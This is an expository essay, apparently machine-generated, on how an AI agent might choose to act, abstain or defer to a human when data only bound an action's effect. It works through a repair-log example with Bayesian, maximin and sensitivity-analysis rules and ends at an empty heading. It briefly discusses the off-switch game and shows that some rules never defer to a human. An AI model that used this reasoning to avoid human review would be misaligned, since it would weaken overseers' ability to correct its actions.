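# Decision rules for AI agents when data only bound the effect of an action

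## When data bound an effect but do not settle it

A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data, combined with credible assumptions, would only narrow it to a range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) formally defines a parameter as partially identified if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it. The values compatible with the data and the assumptions form the identified set, and the ends of that set are the bounds. Statisticians and economists developed the idea mostly for medicine and public policy, where someone has to choose a treatment even though the evidence does not settle whether it helps or harms. An AI agent, meaning software that acts without a person approving each action, faces the same difficulty when it learns from records of earlier decisions. The records show how the actions people took turned out, but not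 how the alternatives would have turned out.

When data only bound the effect of a new action, an AI agent can take the action, keep the status quo or hand the decision to a human. There are four main positions on how it should choose. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible effects and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Under the maximin rule, the agent picks the option with the best worst-case result. Under the minimax-regret rule, it picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The fourth position is that the agent should act only when every possible effect favors the same option, and otherwise defer. These rules lead to different choices even in a simple numerical example.

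### The repair log

Suppose an agent looks after a large computer service and can apply an automated repair when a component fails. Engineers kept a log of past failures. They applied the repair in 60% of them, and it worked in 70% of those cases. They did not record why they left the other 40% unrepaired. A long earlier record shows that half of all failures resolve without the repair. The agent has to decide whether to apply the repair to every failure from now on.

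Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each failure: Y(1), the result if someone applies the repair, and Y(0), the result if nobody does. Each outcome is 1 if the failure is resolved and 0 if it is not. Only one of the two happens. The effect of the repair, written t below, is the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), both taken over all failures. This notation assumes that treating one case does not change the outcome of another and that the treatment comes in a single version, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains.

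The average of Y(0) is 0.5, from the earlier record. For the average of Y(1), split the failures into tried and untried and write q for the success rate that the repair would have had in the untried ones:

success rate = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × q = 0.42 + 0.4q

Because q is a proportion, it lies between 0 and 1, so the success rate lies between 0.42 and 0.82. Subtracting 0.5 puts the effect between −0.08 and +0.32. These worst-case bounds are as tight as the data allow, because every value of q from 0 to 1 fits the log equally well. The effect is zero at q = 0.2, so applying the repair everywhere is an improvement if it would have worked in more than a fifth of the cases where engineers did not apply it.

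In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Molinari traces this derivation to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Manski wanted to know how likely a homeless person was to have a home six months later, but interviewers could find only some of the people they had first spoken to. The people they could not find enter the formula exactly as the untried failures do here. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) applies the same formulas to hospital patients, conditional on each patient's recorded characteristics, and describes them as the most conservative of its bounding methods.

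Without the earlier record, the agent would not know how the repaired failures would have fared if left alone, and would have to bound that as well. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the same method, which sets each unobserved proportion to its logical extremes, 0 and 1. If half of the untried failures in the log had resolved unaided, the effect would lie anywhere between −0.38 and +0.62. When both counterfactual proportions are unknown, the range for a yes-or-no outcome always has width 1 and contains zero, so the log cannot settle the sign of the effect. The earlier record cuts the width to 0.40, assuming that today's failures resemble the earlier ones.

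### Why more logs do not help

More data reduces sampling uncertainty but does not bring the two bounds closer together. The standard error of the estimated lower bound on the success rate is about 0.05 with 100 logged failures, about 0.005 with 10,000, and negligible with a million. The distance between the bounds, however, equals the share of failures in which nobody tried the repair, and that share settles at 40%. Even with a million logs, the effect could lie anywhere from −0.08 to +0.32.

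The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished statistical problems from identification problems in 1949, in the article that introduced the term "identification". Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that more observations reduce statistical problems, but only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce identification problems. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, represent the statistical problem with σ and the identification problem with k. The decision maker sees an estimate that varies around μ with standard deviation σ, and the true effect lies within a known distance k of μ. In the repair example, μ is 0.12 and k is 0.20. Collecting more logs brings σ closer to zero but does not change k.

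If the engineers applied the repair to a random sample of the failures they would normally leave alone, they could estimate q directly. Even without randomising, a log in which they had tried the repair in 90% of failures would give bounds only 0.10 apart. A longer log produced by the same people making the same unrecorded choices would not narrow the bounds.

### What assumptions buy

The other way to narrow the range is to assume something about the untried cases. As Molinari describes it, the usual approach is to start from the data alone, then add assumptions step by step and report how each one affects the range.

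The strongest common assumption is that untried failures are just like tried ones. Then q = 0.7 and the effect is exactly +0.20. An analyst who simply compares the 70% in the log with the 50% in the earlier record makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing. More logs of this kind could not refute it, because it concerns only outcomes that never happened.

A weaker assumption is that the engineers tended to try the repair where it looked promising. That caps q at 0.7 and leaves a range from −0.08 to +0.20, lowering the upper bound but not changing the lower one. Another assumption is that the repair never prevents recovery from a failure that would have resolved by itself, which rules out every negative value. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) makes a similar assumption about drugs, that a higher dose never worsens a patient's disease or removes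 a side effect. He thinks this is often but not always credible in medicine. For an automated repair, it would assume away the harm that a cautious designer worries about.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* also mentions the possibility that people select the treatment in exactly those cases where it does at least as well as the alternative. In the log, this would mean that the engineers held back the repair only where it would have failed and the fault would have cleared unaided. Then q = 0 and the effect of repairing everything would be −0.08. So the effect could be at the bottom of the range simply because the engineers had perfect judgement and the agent would be overruling them where they were right to hold back. Unlike the first assumption, this one can be tested, because it implies that every failure the engineers left unrepaired in the log resolved by itself.

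Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger an analyst's assumptions, the less believable the conclusions drawn from them. This holds almost by definition, because a stronger assumption rules out more possibilities and so has more ways to be false, but it is not a theorem. The law draws attention to the credibility lost by adding assumptions. Two agents may use the same log, yet one reports +0.20 and the other reports "between −0.08 and +0.32" because the first made an additional assumption, which someone should defend.

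*Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled and coherent but warns that researchers who report only bounds can leave out relevant findings. Two data sets can give identical bounds on an average effect even though only one contains clear evidence of a benefit for some subgroup. It is therefore sensible to report such evidence alongside the bounds.

### A dial between no assumption and a full one

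Sensitivity analysis uses a single number to set an assumption between "the untried cases are just like the tried ones" and "anything is possible." It addresses hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor may have influenced both whether the engineers tried the repair and how things turned out. This number, the sensitivity parameter Λ (capital lambda, at least 1), limits how strong that influence may have been.

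Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state the definition, which goes back to the statistician Zhiqiang Tan. Let e(x) be the probability that a case with recorded features x received the treatment, and e₀(x, u) the same probability once the hidden factors u are known as well. The odds of treatment are the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. The assumption is that

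1/Λ ≤ odds given x and u ÷ odds given x alone ≤ Λ

or, written out, that e₀(x, u)/(1 − e₀(x, u)) divided by e(x)/(1 − e(x)) lies between 1/Λ and Λ. Learning the hidden factors can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ in either direction. When Λ = 1 they change nothing and there is no hidden confounding. The model requires no list of what the hidden factors are or how they work.

Applying this to the repair log requires a limit on outcomes, which follows from Bayes' rule. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) shows the derivation for treatments given in two successive periods. For a single decision, Tan (2022) states in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* that, among the untreated, the probability of any given outcome under treatment is between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability among the treated. The example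 has two outcomes, so q/0.7 and (1 − q)/0.3 must both lie between 1/Λ and Λ.

| Λ | Success rate q in the untried cases | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 to 0.80 | +0.14 to +0.24 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.85 | +0.08 to +0.26 |
| 3.5 | 0.20 to 0.91 | 0.00 to +0.29 |
| 5 | 0.14 to 0.94 | −0.02 to +0.30 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 | −0.08 to +0.32 |

The repair is certain to help as long as Λ stays below 3.5. In the worst case at that value, the engineers tried the repair on 84% of the failures it could fix and on 36% of those it could not. That degree of skill is plausible for people who know their system well, so a designer would need a reason from outside the log to rule it out. Λ is an assumption like the others, except that it is expressed as a number.

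The width of the bounds also depends on how the analyst computes them. Dorn and Guo show that a popular earlier method gives ranges that are too wide even with infinite data, because it allows hidden factors that contradict the recorded ones. In one of their examples, with Λ = 2, the true range for an average outcome runs from about −0.27 to +0.27, while the earlier method's range can be wider by any factor, depending on how much the recorded features vary. An agent that relied on such loose bounds could treat a question as unsettled when its data and assumptions were enough to settle it.

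### Act, abstain or defer

With no limit on Λ, the true effect t lies between −0.08 and +0.32. An option's payoff is the change in the share of failures resolved, relative to keeping the status quo. Acting applies the repair everywhere and has a payoff of t. Abstaining keeps the status quo, so its payoff is 0. Deferring hands the decision to a human, who in this idealised example knows the sign of t and chooses accordingly. Involving the human lowers the payoff by 0.03, so deferring has a payoff of max(t, 0) − 0.03. (Many machine-learning papers use "abstain" for what is called deferring here.) Some systems learn from past cases when to defer, but this example takes the human's skill and the 0.03 reduction as given.

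A state is one full description of how the world might be, and in this example the only part of it that matters is t. Four possible states give these payoffs:

| True effect t | Act | Abstain | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.17 |
| +0.32 | +0.32 | 0 | +0.29 |

The regret of a choice in a given state is how far it falls short of the best choice in that state. If t is +0.20, acting has no regret, abstaining has a regret of 0.20 and deferring has a regret of 0.03. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of regret as the compensation a decision maker would owe for having assigned the wrong treatment. Regret is well defined in every state, but the agent cannot compute its actual regret without knowing which state it is in.

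One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Dominance is hard to argue with where it applies, and acting would dominate both alternatives if the bounds were +0.02 and +0.32. With the actual bounds, no option dominates another. Acting beats abstaining only when t is positive, and beats deferring only when t is above −0.03. Abstaining beats deferring only when t is below +0.03. Deferring is never the best option in any single state, since someone who knew t would act or abstain and avoid the 0.03 lost by deferring. But neither alternative, nor any mixture of the two, does at least as well as deferring across the whole range. Acting in a fraction of cases and abstaining in the rest does as well as deferring at t = −0.08 only if the fraction is at most 37.5%, and at t = +0.32 only if it is at least about 91%.

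Manski uses Daniel Ellsberg's term "ambiguity" for this situation, in which no feasible action dominates all the others and the decision maker has no probability distribution over the states.

### Every rule survives

Before the data arrive, an agent needs a decision rule, a plan that specifies for every possible data set how likely it is to act (or in what fraction of cases). One might still hope that dominance would at least rule out plans that look plainly foolish, such as tossing a coin whatever the data, or acting only when the estimated effect is very negative.

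*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies the choice between a new policy and the status quo after seeing data with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise around a mean μ. Partial identification is nontrivial if, for some open set of values of μ, the lower bound on the effect is below zero and the upper bound is above it. In the repair example, with k = 0.20, this holds for every μ between −0.20 and +0.20. A rule is admissible if no other rule has at least as high an expected payoff in every state and a higher one in some state. The paper proves that every decision rule is admissible under nontrivial partial identification, so admissibility does not rule any out.

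To prove this, suppose a rule d′ dominates a rule d. For any μ in the open set, there are two states with that μ, one in which the new policy helps and one in which it harms, and the data have the same distribution in both. To do at least as well as d in both states, d′ must act at least as often on average in the first and at most as often in the second. Since the data have the same distribution in both, the two rules must act equally often on average, for every μ in the set. Gaussian data are complete, meaning that if a function of the data averages to zero for every μ in an open set, it is zero except on data sets that have probability zero. The difference between d′ and d is such a function, so the two rules are the same except on those data sets, and d′ does not dominate d.

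The theorem covers only acting and abstaining, but its argument extends to deferral in the repair example. Deferring more often than d would do worse at t = 0. Deferring less often would do worse at one end of the range or the other, because no mixture of acting and abstaining can replace deferral at both ends. Once the frequency of deferral is fixed, the original argument applies.

By contrast, suppose the data reveal the effect up to noise, and the agent sees a single Gaussian reading centred on the true effect. A 1956 result of Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin then implies that some threshold rule, of the form "act if the reading exceeds c", dominates any rule of another form. This rules out tossing a coin or acting only when the reading is unfavourable, so designers can disagree only about the value of c. Partial identification removes this restriction to threshold rules, a result that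 Montiel Olea and colleagues call surprising.

The result depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose the reading equals μ plus an error spread evenly between −1 and +1, and the true effect lies within 1 of μ. A reading above 2 then proves that μ exceeds 1 and the effect is positive, and a reading below −2 proves that the effect is negative. So a rule that acts above 2, abstains below −2 and tosses a coin in between dominates the rule that always tosses a coin. With Gaussian noise, it no longer does. Suppose μ is slightly above zero but the effect is negative. A reading above 2 is then more likely than one below −2, so the new rule acts more often than the coin toss and does slightly worse. Montiel Olea and colleagues do not know whether completeness is necessary for their theorem, but the example with evenly spread errors shows that the theorem can fail without it. This exception does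 not help with the repair log, because counts of successes and failures follow a distribution that has the completeness property, and a more general version of the theorem covers them.

The paper also offers a more optimistic reading: every procedure in the literature is at least admissible, so it does better than any given rival in some states. That is true, but it holds equally for all four positions and for the coin toss, so an argument for any one of them has to appeal to something stronger than dominance.

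## The Bayesian position: put a probability on what the data leave open

Bayesians appeal to consistency where dominance gives no answer. They argue that an agent that ranks its options without contradicting itself already behaves as if it had a probability for every state, so it may as well state those probabilities and use them. In Manski's notation, c is an option, s is a state, w(c, s) is the payoff of that option in that state, and π is the agent's probability distribution over the states. The agent picks the c that maximises the average payoff

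∫ w(c, s) dπ

Statisticians call π a prior before the agent sees the data and a posterior after the agent updates on them. In the repair example, the average payoff of acting is the mean of the true effect t.

### The argument from consistency

The best-known version comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out postulates for ranking plans under uncertainty. The first requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and if it prefers acting to deferring and deferring to abstaining, it also prefers acting to abstaining. The second is the sure-thing principle. If two plans lead to the same result whenever the repair does harm, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it helps, and changing the result they share should not reverse that choice. With a few additional technical postulates,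 Savage proved that such an agent chooses as if it had given each state a probability and each outcome a numerical utility, and then chosen the plan with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

People violate the sure-thing principle in a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage at first chose this way too. He then pictured each choice as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he picks, and the other 11 offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He reversed his second preference and believed he had corrected an error. But someone who keeps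 both preferences after the same reflection is rejecting the principle without making a logical mistake.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, used a betting argument instead. Suppose an agent would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the repair helps, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. The agent would spend 1.20 on the two tickets and get back 1 whether or not the repair helps. An agent avoids sure losses of this kind only if its prices follow the rules of probability.

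The expected-value rule appeals to designers because one calculation covers every decision. It ranks acting, abstaining and deferring on a single scale, and adding a fourth option never changes the order of the first three. Designers can also use it to weigh a large, unlikely harm against a small, likely gain, and to calculate the value of more information.

### Different priors, different choices

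Suppose the agent spreads its probability evenly over the range from −0.08 to +0.32. Acting then has an average payoff of 0.12, the midpoint. The average of max(t, 0) is 0.128, so deferring is worth 0.128 − 0.03 = 0.098, and abstaining is worth 0. The agent therefore acts. Knowing the sign of t would raise its average payoff by only 0.008, which is the 20% probability that the repair does harm multiplied by the average size of that harm, 0.04. Deferring reduces the payoff by 0.03, nearly four times that gain.

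Now suppose the agent considers only the two ends of the range possible, with probability p on −0.08 and 1 − p on +0.32. The average payoffs are:

- acting: 0.32 − 0.40p
- deferring: 0.29 − 0.32p
- abstaining: 0

Acting is best when p is below 0.375, deferring when p is between 0.375 and about 0.906, and abstaining when p is above that. So each option is best under some prior on the same range.

| Prior on the effect | Probability of harm | Act | Defer | Value of knowing the sign of t | Choice |
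|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 20% | 0.12 | 0.098 | 0.008 | Act |
| Jeffreys prior | 30% | 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.016 | Act |
| Half on each end | 50% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 | Defer |
| 85% on −0.08, 15% on +0.32 | 85% | −0.02 | 0.018 | 0.048 | Defer |
| 95% on −0.08, 5% on +0.32 | 95% | −0.06 | −0.014 | 0.016 | Abstain |

The first three priors are all symmetric around a mean of 0.12, and a designer could defend any of them as neutral. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown proportion, puts more weight near the ends than an even spread does. Using it for q, the success rate the repair would have had in the untried cases, doubles the value of knowing the sign of t. If the penalty for using a human's time were 0.01 instead of 0.03, an agent with the Jeffreys prior would defer, while an agent with the even spread would act.

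So whether the agent defers does not depend only on the mean effect. With p = 0.4, the mean effect is 0.16, which is higher than under the even spread, but the agent defers because it also expects more harm from acting (0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032).

### What information is worth

Bayesian theory also explains why an agent should want evidence at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change the choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let g(e, c) be the probability of test result e multiplied by the average payoff of option c given that result. An agent that ignores the test must choose one option for all results, while an agent that looks can choose separately after each:

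Σₑ maxᶜ g(e, c) ≥ maxᶜ Σₑ g(e, c)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that looks could still pick the same option after every result, so switching when a result makes another option better can only add value.

The result is older than Good's paper. Skyrms traces it to an unpublished note that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

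In the repair example, once the log is long, further entries are worth nothing to the agent because they would not change its choice. Random trials of the repair in the untried cases could change it, but an agent with the even spread would place no value on running only three trials. Even if all three failed, its estimate of q would fall only to 0.2, where the average effect is zero. Four failures in four trials would make the average effect negative, at −0.013. The agent gives four failures a probability of one in five, so four free trials are worth about 0.003 to it.

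Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, which Skyrms sets out. The test must not change what it measures. In Skyrms's example, lighting a match to check that it is dry uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on the result and then choose the best option. An agent that expected someone to tamper with its reasoning before it saw the result could rationally decline free evidence. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the state of the world.

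### The part of the prior that data cannot reach

With enough data, two Bayesians who start from different priors usually come to agree, provided that neither has ruled out the truth in advance. Under partial identification they may never agree. To see why, write φ for everything an endless log would reveal, here the share of failures that engineers tried to repair and the success rate among those. The agent's prior splits into two parts:

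prior(φ, q) = prior(φ) × prior(q given φ)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed log in each state. That probability depends on φ but not on q, since every value of q fits the log equally well. The likelihood therefore changes only the first part:

posterior(φ, q) = posterior(φ) × prior(q given φ)

As the log grows, the posterior for φ converges to the true values, 60% and 70%, but the second part, the conditional prior, does not change.

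Two agents can see the same data and still choose differently. The first spreads its probability for q evenly from 0 to 1. The second starts with the beliefs the first would have after seeing the repair fail in eight out of eight untried cases, so its average for q is 0.1. Neither rules out any value of q. After a million log entries, both are practically certain of the 60% and the 70%, but neither has a reason to change its beliefs about q. The first still expects an effect of +0.12 and acts. The second expects −0.04 and abstains, since deferring would also have a negative average payoff.

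Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums this up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse such a model by supplying a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. Those quantities can be hard to spot. Suppose an agent assumes that the repair would have worked about 30 percentage points less often in the untried cases than in the tried ones. As the agent learns from the log that the repair worked in 70% of the tried cases, its estimate of q moves towards 40% and becomes more precise. The log contains no evidence about the 30-point difference, even though the agent appears to be learning about the untried cases.

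*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) extends the result from this simple model to models that do not divide neatly into a revealed part and a hidden part. In those models too, the data only locate the region of possible values, and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it.

Suppose an agent's prior density for t, given the long-run log, rises in a straight line from zero at −0.08 to a peak at +0.32. If the agent reports the narrowest range that holds 90% of the probability, that range runs from about +0.05 to +0.32. A reader would take this as strong evidence that the repair helps, although the log is equally compatible with −0.08. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that in large samples Bayesian sets of this type leave out part of the estimated identified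 set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its ends. They recommend reporting the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside the Bayesian result.

Some recent Bayesian work avoids the conditional prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what can be learned from the data and uses it to derive a posterior for the identified set. An agent that did this with the repair log would report the range from −0.08 to +0.32, with some sampling uncertainty about its endpoints. This report is more transparent, but it gives no average effect, so the agent would need another rule to choose an action.

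### Where the prior comes from

The main objection is that a Bayesian decision is justified only if someone can supply a credible subjective prior, which is often difficult. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) cite Manski for this criticism in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. They add that the problem is worse under partial identification, because the decision depends on the prior for what the data leave open, however large the sample. Their own method averages over what the data can reveal and guards against the worst case for the rest.

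Savage's postulates imply that people can determine their own probabilities to any degree of accuracy, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. Rough probabilities do little harm when data will later correct them. In the repair example, though, an agent that considers only the two ends of the range possible will act if p = 0.35 and defer if p = 0.40, and few people could say which number describes their beliefs.

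Bayesians reply that an agent that refuses to state a prior must still act, abstain or defer. If only the two ends of the range are possible, an agent that abstains chooses as if harm had a probability of at least 90.6%. Stating the probability lets others see this assumption and challenge it. A Bayesian can also use evidence from outside the log, such as how well the same engineers judged repairs on other systems.

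The reply shows that abstaining is not neutral, but not that the agent's choice should come from a prior. Someone can always work backwards from a single choice to a probability that would justify it, but that gives no reason to have made the choice. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, comparing the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is fairly convincing when the designer has seen many similar repairs, and much less so when the only support for the prior is that some prior was needed.

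Only a minority of economists take the Bayesian approach to this problem. Opocher reports that theoretical work on policy choice mostly uses minimax criteria, and Gary Chamberlain's 2011 work on Bayesian treatment choice is the only exception among the papers on partially identified treatments that Christensen and colleagues list. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compromises by using a set of priors, but *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities.

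### When a Bayesian agent asks for help

How cautious a Bayesian agent is depends on how much weight its prior gives to harm. Deferring beats acting only if the expected harm from acting exceeds 0.03. The repair can lower the success rate by at most 0.08, so an agent that gives harm a probability below 37.5% will never defer, whatever the rest of its prior. The same comparison between expected harm and the loss from asking underlies the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI system would let a human switch it off.

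A longer log can also lead the agent to act without asking. Suppose an agent knows that engineers tried the repair in 60% of failures but has not yet seen how any of those repairs turned out. It puts a uniform prior on the success rate in the tried cases and another on the rate in the untried cases. Knowing the sign of t is then worth 0.086 to the agent, and it defers. After a long log, that value falls to 0.008 and the agent acts. It has learned about the tried cases, but its estimate of the remaining risk depends entirely on a prior for the untried cases that nobody has checked.

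An over-optimistic agent is more likely to discover its mistake than an over-pessimistic one. If it starts repairing every failure and records the results, those records will cover the cases the engineers used to leave alone, and a success rate of 42% would soon show that the agent was wrong. But this would happen only after the harm, which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible. An over-pessimistic agent that abstains produces no such records, so it may never find out that it was wrong.

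A designer who wants more caution can build it into the payoffs as well as the prior. With the even spread, the agent switches from acting to deferring if it weights harm more than 3.75 times as heavily as benefit. The choice of weight is as much a judgement as the prior, but a designer can state it openly and an overseer can dispute it. The prior may be harder to find, because an overseer who sees only an average effect of +0.12 cannot tell how much of that figure came from the log rather than the prior.

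## The maximin position: choose the best guaranteed result

A maximin agent needs no prior, so an overseer has none to dispute. It picks the option whose lowest payoff over all possible states is highest:

maxᶜ minₛ w(c, s)

In the repair example, the lowest payoff is −0.08 for acting, −0.03 for deferring and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstains. Repairing only a fraction of the failures does not help, because the worst payoff is then −0.08 times that fraction.

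With these payoffs, a maximin agent never defers to the human, whatever the bounds, even though the human in this example always knows whether the repair helps. In the worst state, the human would tell the agent to leave the failures alone, which it can do without asking and so avoid the 0.03 deduction for deferring. The agent still wouldn't defer if the deduction were only 0.001. If the lower bound were +0.02, the agent would act rather than defer, because acting would guarantee 0.02 and deferring only −0.01.

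### The case for a guarantee

Maximising an average makes most sense for someone who faces many similar decisions and can make up a loss on one with gains on others. An agent whose repair wipes the only copy of a customer's records cannot make up that loss. Maximin limits the damage in advance, and the limit holds under every prior on the same states. Maximin also suits an agent that faces attackers. If they know how the agent chooses, they can steer it towards cases where its repair does harm, and past averages are then a poor guide.

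The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this kind of caution an axiomatic basis in 1989. Like Savage, they require a complete and transitive ranking of plans. But they relax the requirement that mixing two plans with a third never changes their order, applying it only when the third plan has the same result in every state. An uncertain third plan might offset the risks of one of the two and not the other. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that an agent indifferent between two plans likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one.

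Suppose one ticket is worth 1 if the repair helps, and another is worth 1 if it does not. A cautious agent might value each ticket at 0.40. If a fair coin decides which ticket it gets, it values the toss at 0.50, because its chance of winning is one half whether or not the repair helps. An expected-value agent could not value the toss above two equally good tickets, because it values a mixture of two equally good plans the same as either plan.

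With some technical conditions, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that such an agent has a set C of priors and values each option at its average payoff under the worst of them:

value of c = min over π in C of ∫ w(c, s) dπ

This is maxmin expected utility. It is the expected-value rule if C contains a single prior, and maximin if C contains every prior on the range. The axioms don't specify the size of C, but that size determines the choice. Suppose only the two ends of the repair's range are possible, and C contains every probability of harm up to some cap. With a cap of 30% the agent acts, with 50% it defers, and with 95% it abstains. In each case it makes the same choice as a Bayesian who believes the probability of harm equals the cap.

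De Finetti's betting argument is weaker against this agent than it first seems, because the agent avoids a sure loss by having different prices for buying and selling. It pays at most 0.40 for each ticket, so the pair costs it at most 0.80 and returns 1. But if someone offers it the tickets one at a time for 0.45 each, and it judges each offer separately, it refuses both and misses a certain profit of 0.10.

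### Ignoring the data

So far the agent has known that the range is −0.08 to +0.32. An agent that fixes its decision rule before the data arrive has to consider every range the data might reveal, which makes maximin much more extreme. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that "keep the status quo whatever the data show" is a maximin rule under two conditions. The new policy must be no better than the status quo in at least one state, and the status quo's lowest payoff across all such states must equal its lowest payoff across all states.

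The proof uses the states in which the new policy is no better than the status quo. In any such state, a decision rule gets at most the status quo payoff wherever it acts. Its worst payoff therefore cannot exceed the lowest status quo payoff over these states. By the second condition, never acting guarantees that amount. In the repair example, the status quo payoff is 0 in every state, so the conditions hold if at least one possible effect is zero or negative.

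This result does not depend on partial identification. Suppose the agent will see 100 randomised trials of the repair and plans to act only if all 100 succeed. If the repair's true success rate is 49%, slightly below the 50% rate at which failures resolve without it, the chance of 100 successes is about one in 10³¹. The plan then has an average payoff just below zero, while never acting has a payoff of zero. Under maximin, the agent therefore never acts, even after 100 successes in a row, which would be very strong evidence that the repair helps. Savage complained of such pessimism in 1951, and Manski proved a similar result in 2004 for an innovation whose effect the data could reveal.

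If the outcome of the status quo is uncertain too, maximin may not help the agent choose. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, every decision rule is typically maximin. Suppose the agent cannot exclude a state in which no failure is ever resolved, whether or not the agent attempts a repair. Every plan then has the same worst case, a success rate of zero, so by the maximin criterion, tossing a coin is as good as any other plan.

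Defenders of maximin have answered by using the data to rule out some states, then taking the worst case over those that remain. They accept a small probability that the data are misleading.

### Guaranteed improvement over a baseline

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, usually current practice. They call this minimax regret, but it is maximin applied to improvements, because they measure the shortfall from the baseline rather than from the best choice in each state.

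Their method starts with a standard correction for selective treatment, which weights each logged case by one over the probability of the treatment it received. In the repair log, each repaired failure gets a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67. If hidden factors may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by up to Λ, the correct weight could be anywhere from 1 + 0.67/Λ to 1 + 0.67Λ. For each policy, the method finds the weights within these limits that give the worst estimated result. It then picks the policy whose worst estimate is best.

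With Λ = 2, the weights run from 1.33 to 2.33. Giving successful repairs the lowest weight and failed ones the highest lowers the logged success rate from 70% to 57%. This is still above the 50% without repair, so the agent acts. It would stop acting at a Λ of about 2.8, well below the 3.5 that exact bounds allow, because the method's bounds are loose, as Dorn and Guo identified. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise the method because this looseness makes its policies too conservative, and they derive exact bounds instead. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also extends exact bounds to improvement over a baseline, and its estimator performed best in simulations as hidden confounding grew.

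Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The guarantee requires that the baseline is among the policies considered, that every treatment had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case, and that Λ is large enough to cover the real confounding. If Λ is too small, the guarantee fails, and more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

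Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, where hidden confounding had already misled doctors. Observational research had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a clinical trial had to stop its treatment arm early because heart disease rose. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an artificial bonus for treatment. They varied this bonus to represent the therapy's other benefits. When treatment was bad for almost everyone, the robust method avoided the harm that ordinary methods caused but could not improve on treating nobody. With a moderate bonus, the ordinary methods still caused harm, while the robust method achieved an improvement for some values of Λ. With a large bonus, the robust method treated too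 few women and did worse than the ordinary methods. This is what one would expect of a rule that gives up some benefits to avoid harm, but because the bonus was artificial, the experiment cannot show how often each situation arises in practice.

An agent that acts repeatedly needs more assumptions. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) bound the long-run value of a policy followed indefinitely, assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden factors. They warn that without this assumption, the analysis might have to be "exponentially conservative". An automated repair could easily violate the assumption, for instance if each repair caused unrecorded wear.

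### The choice of baseline

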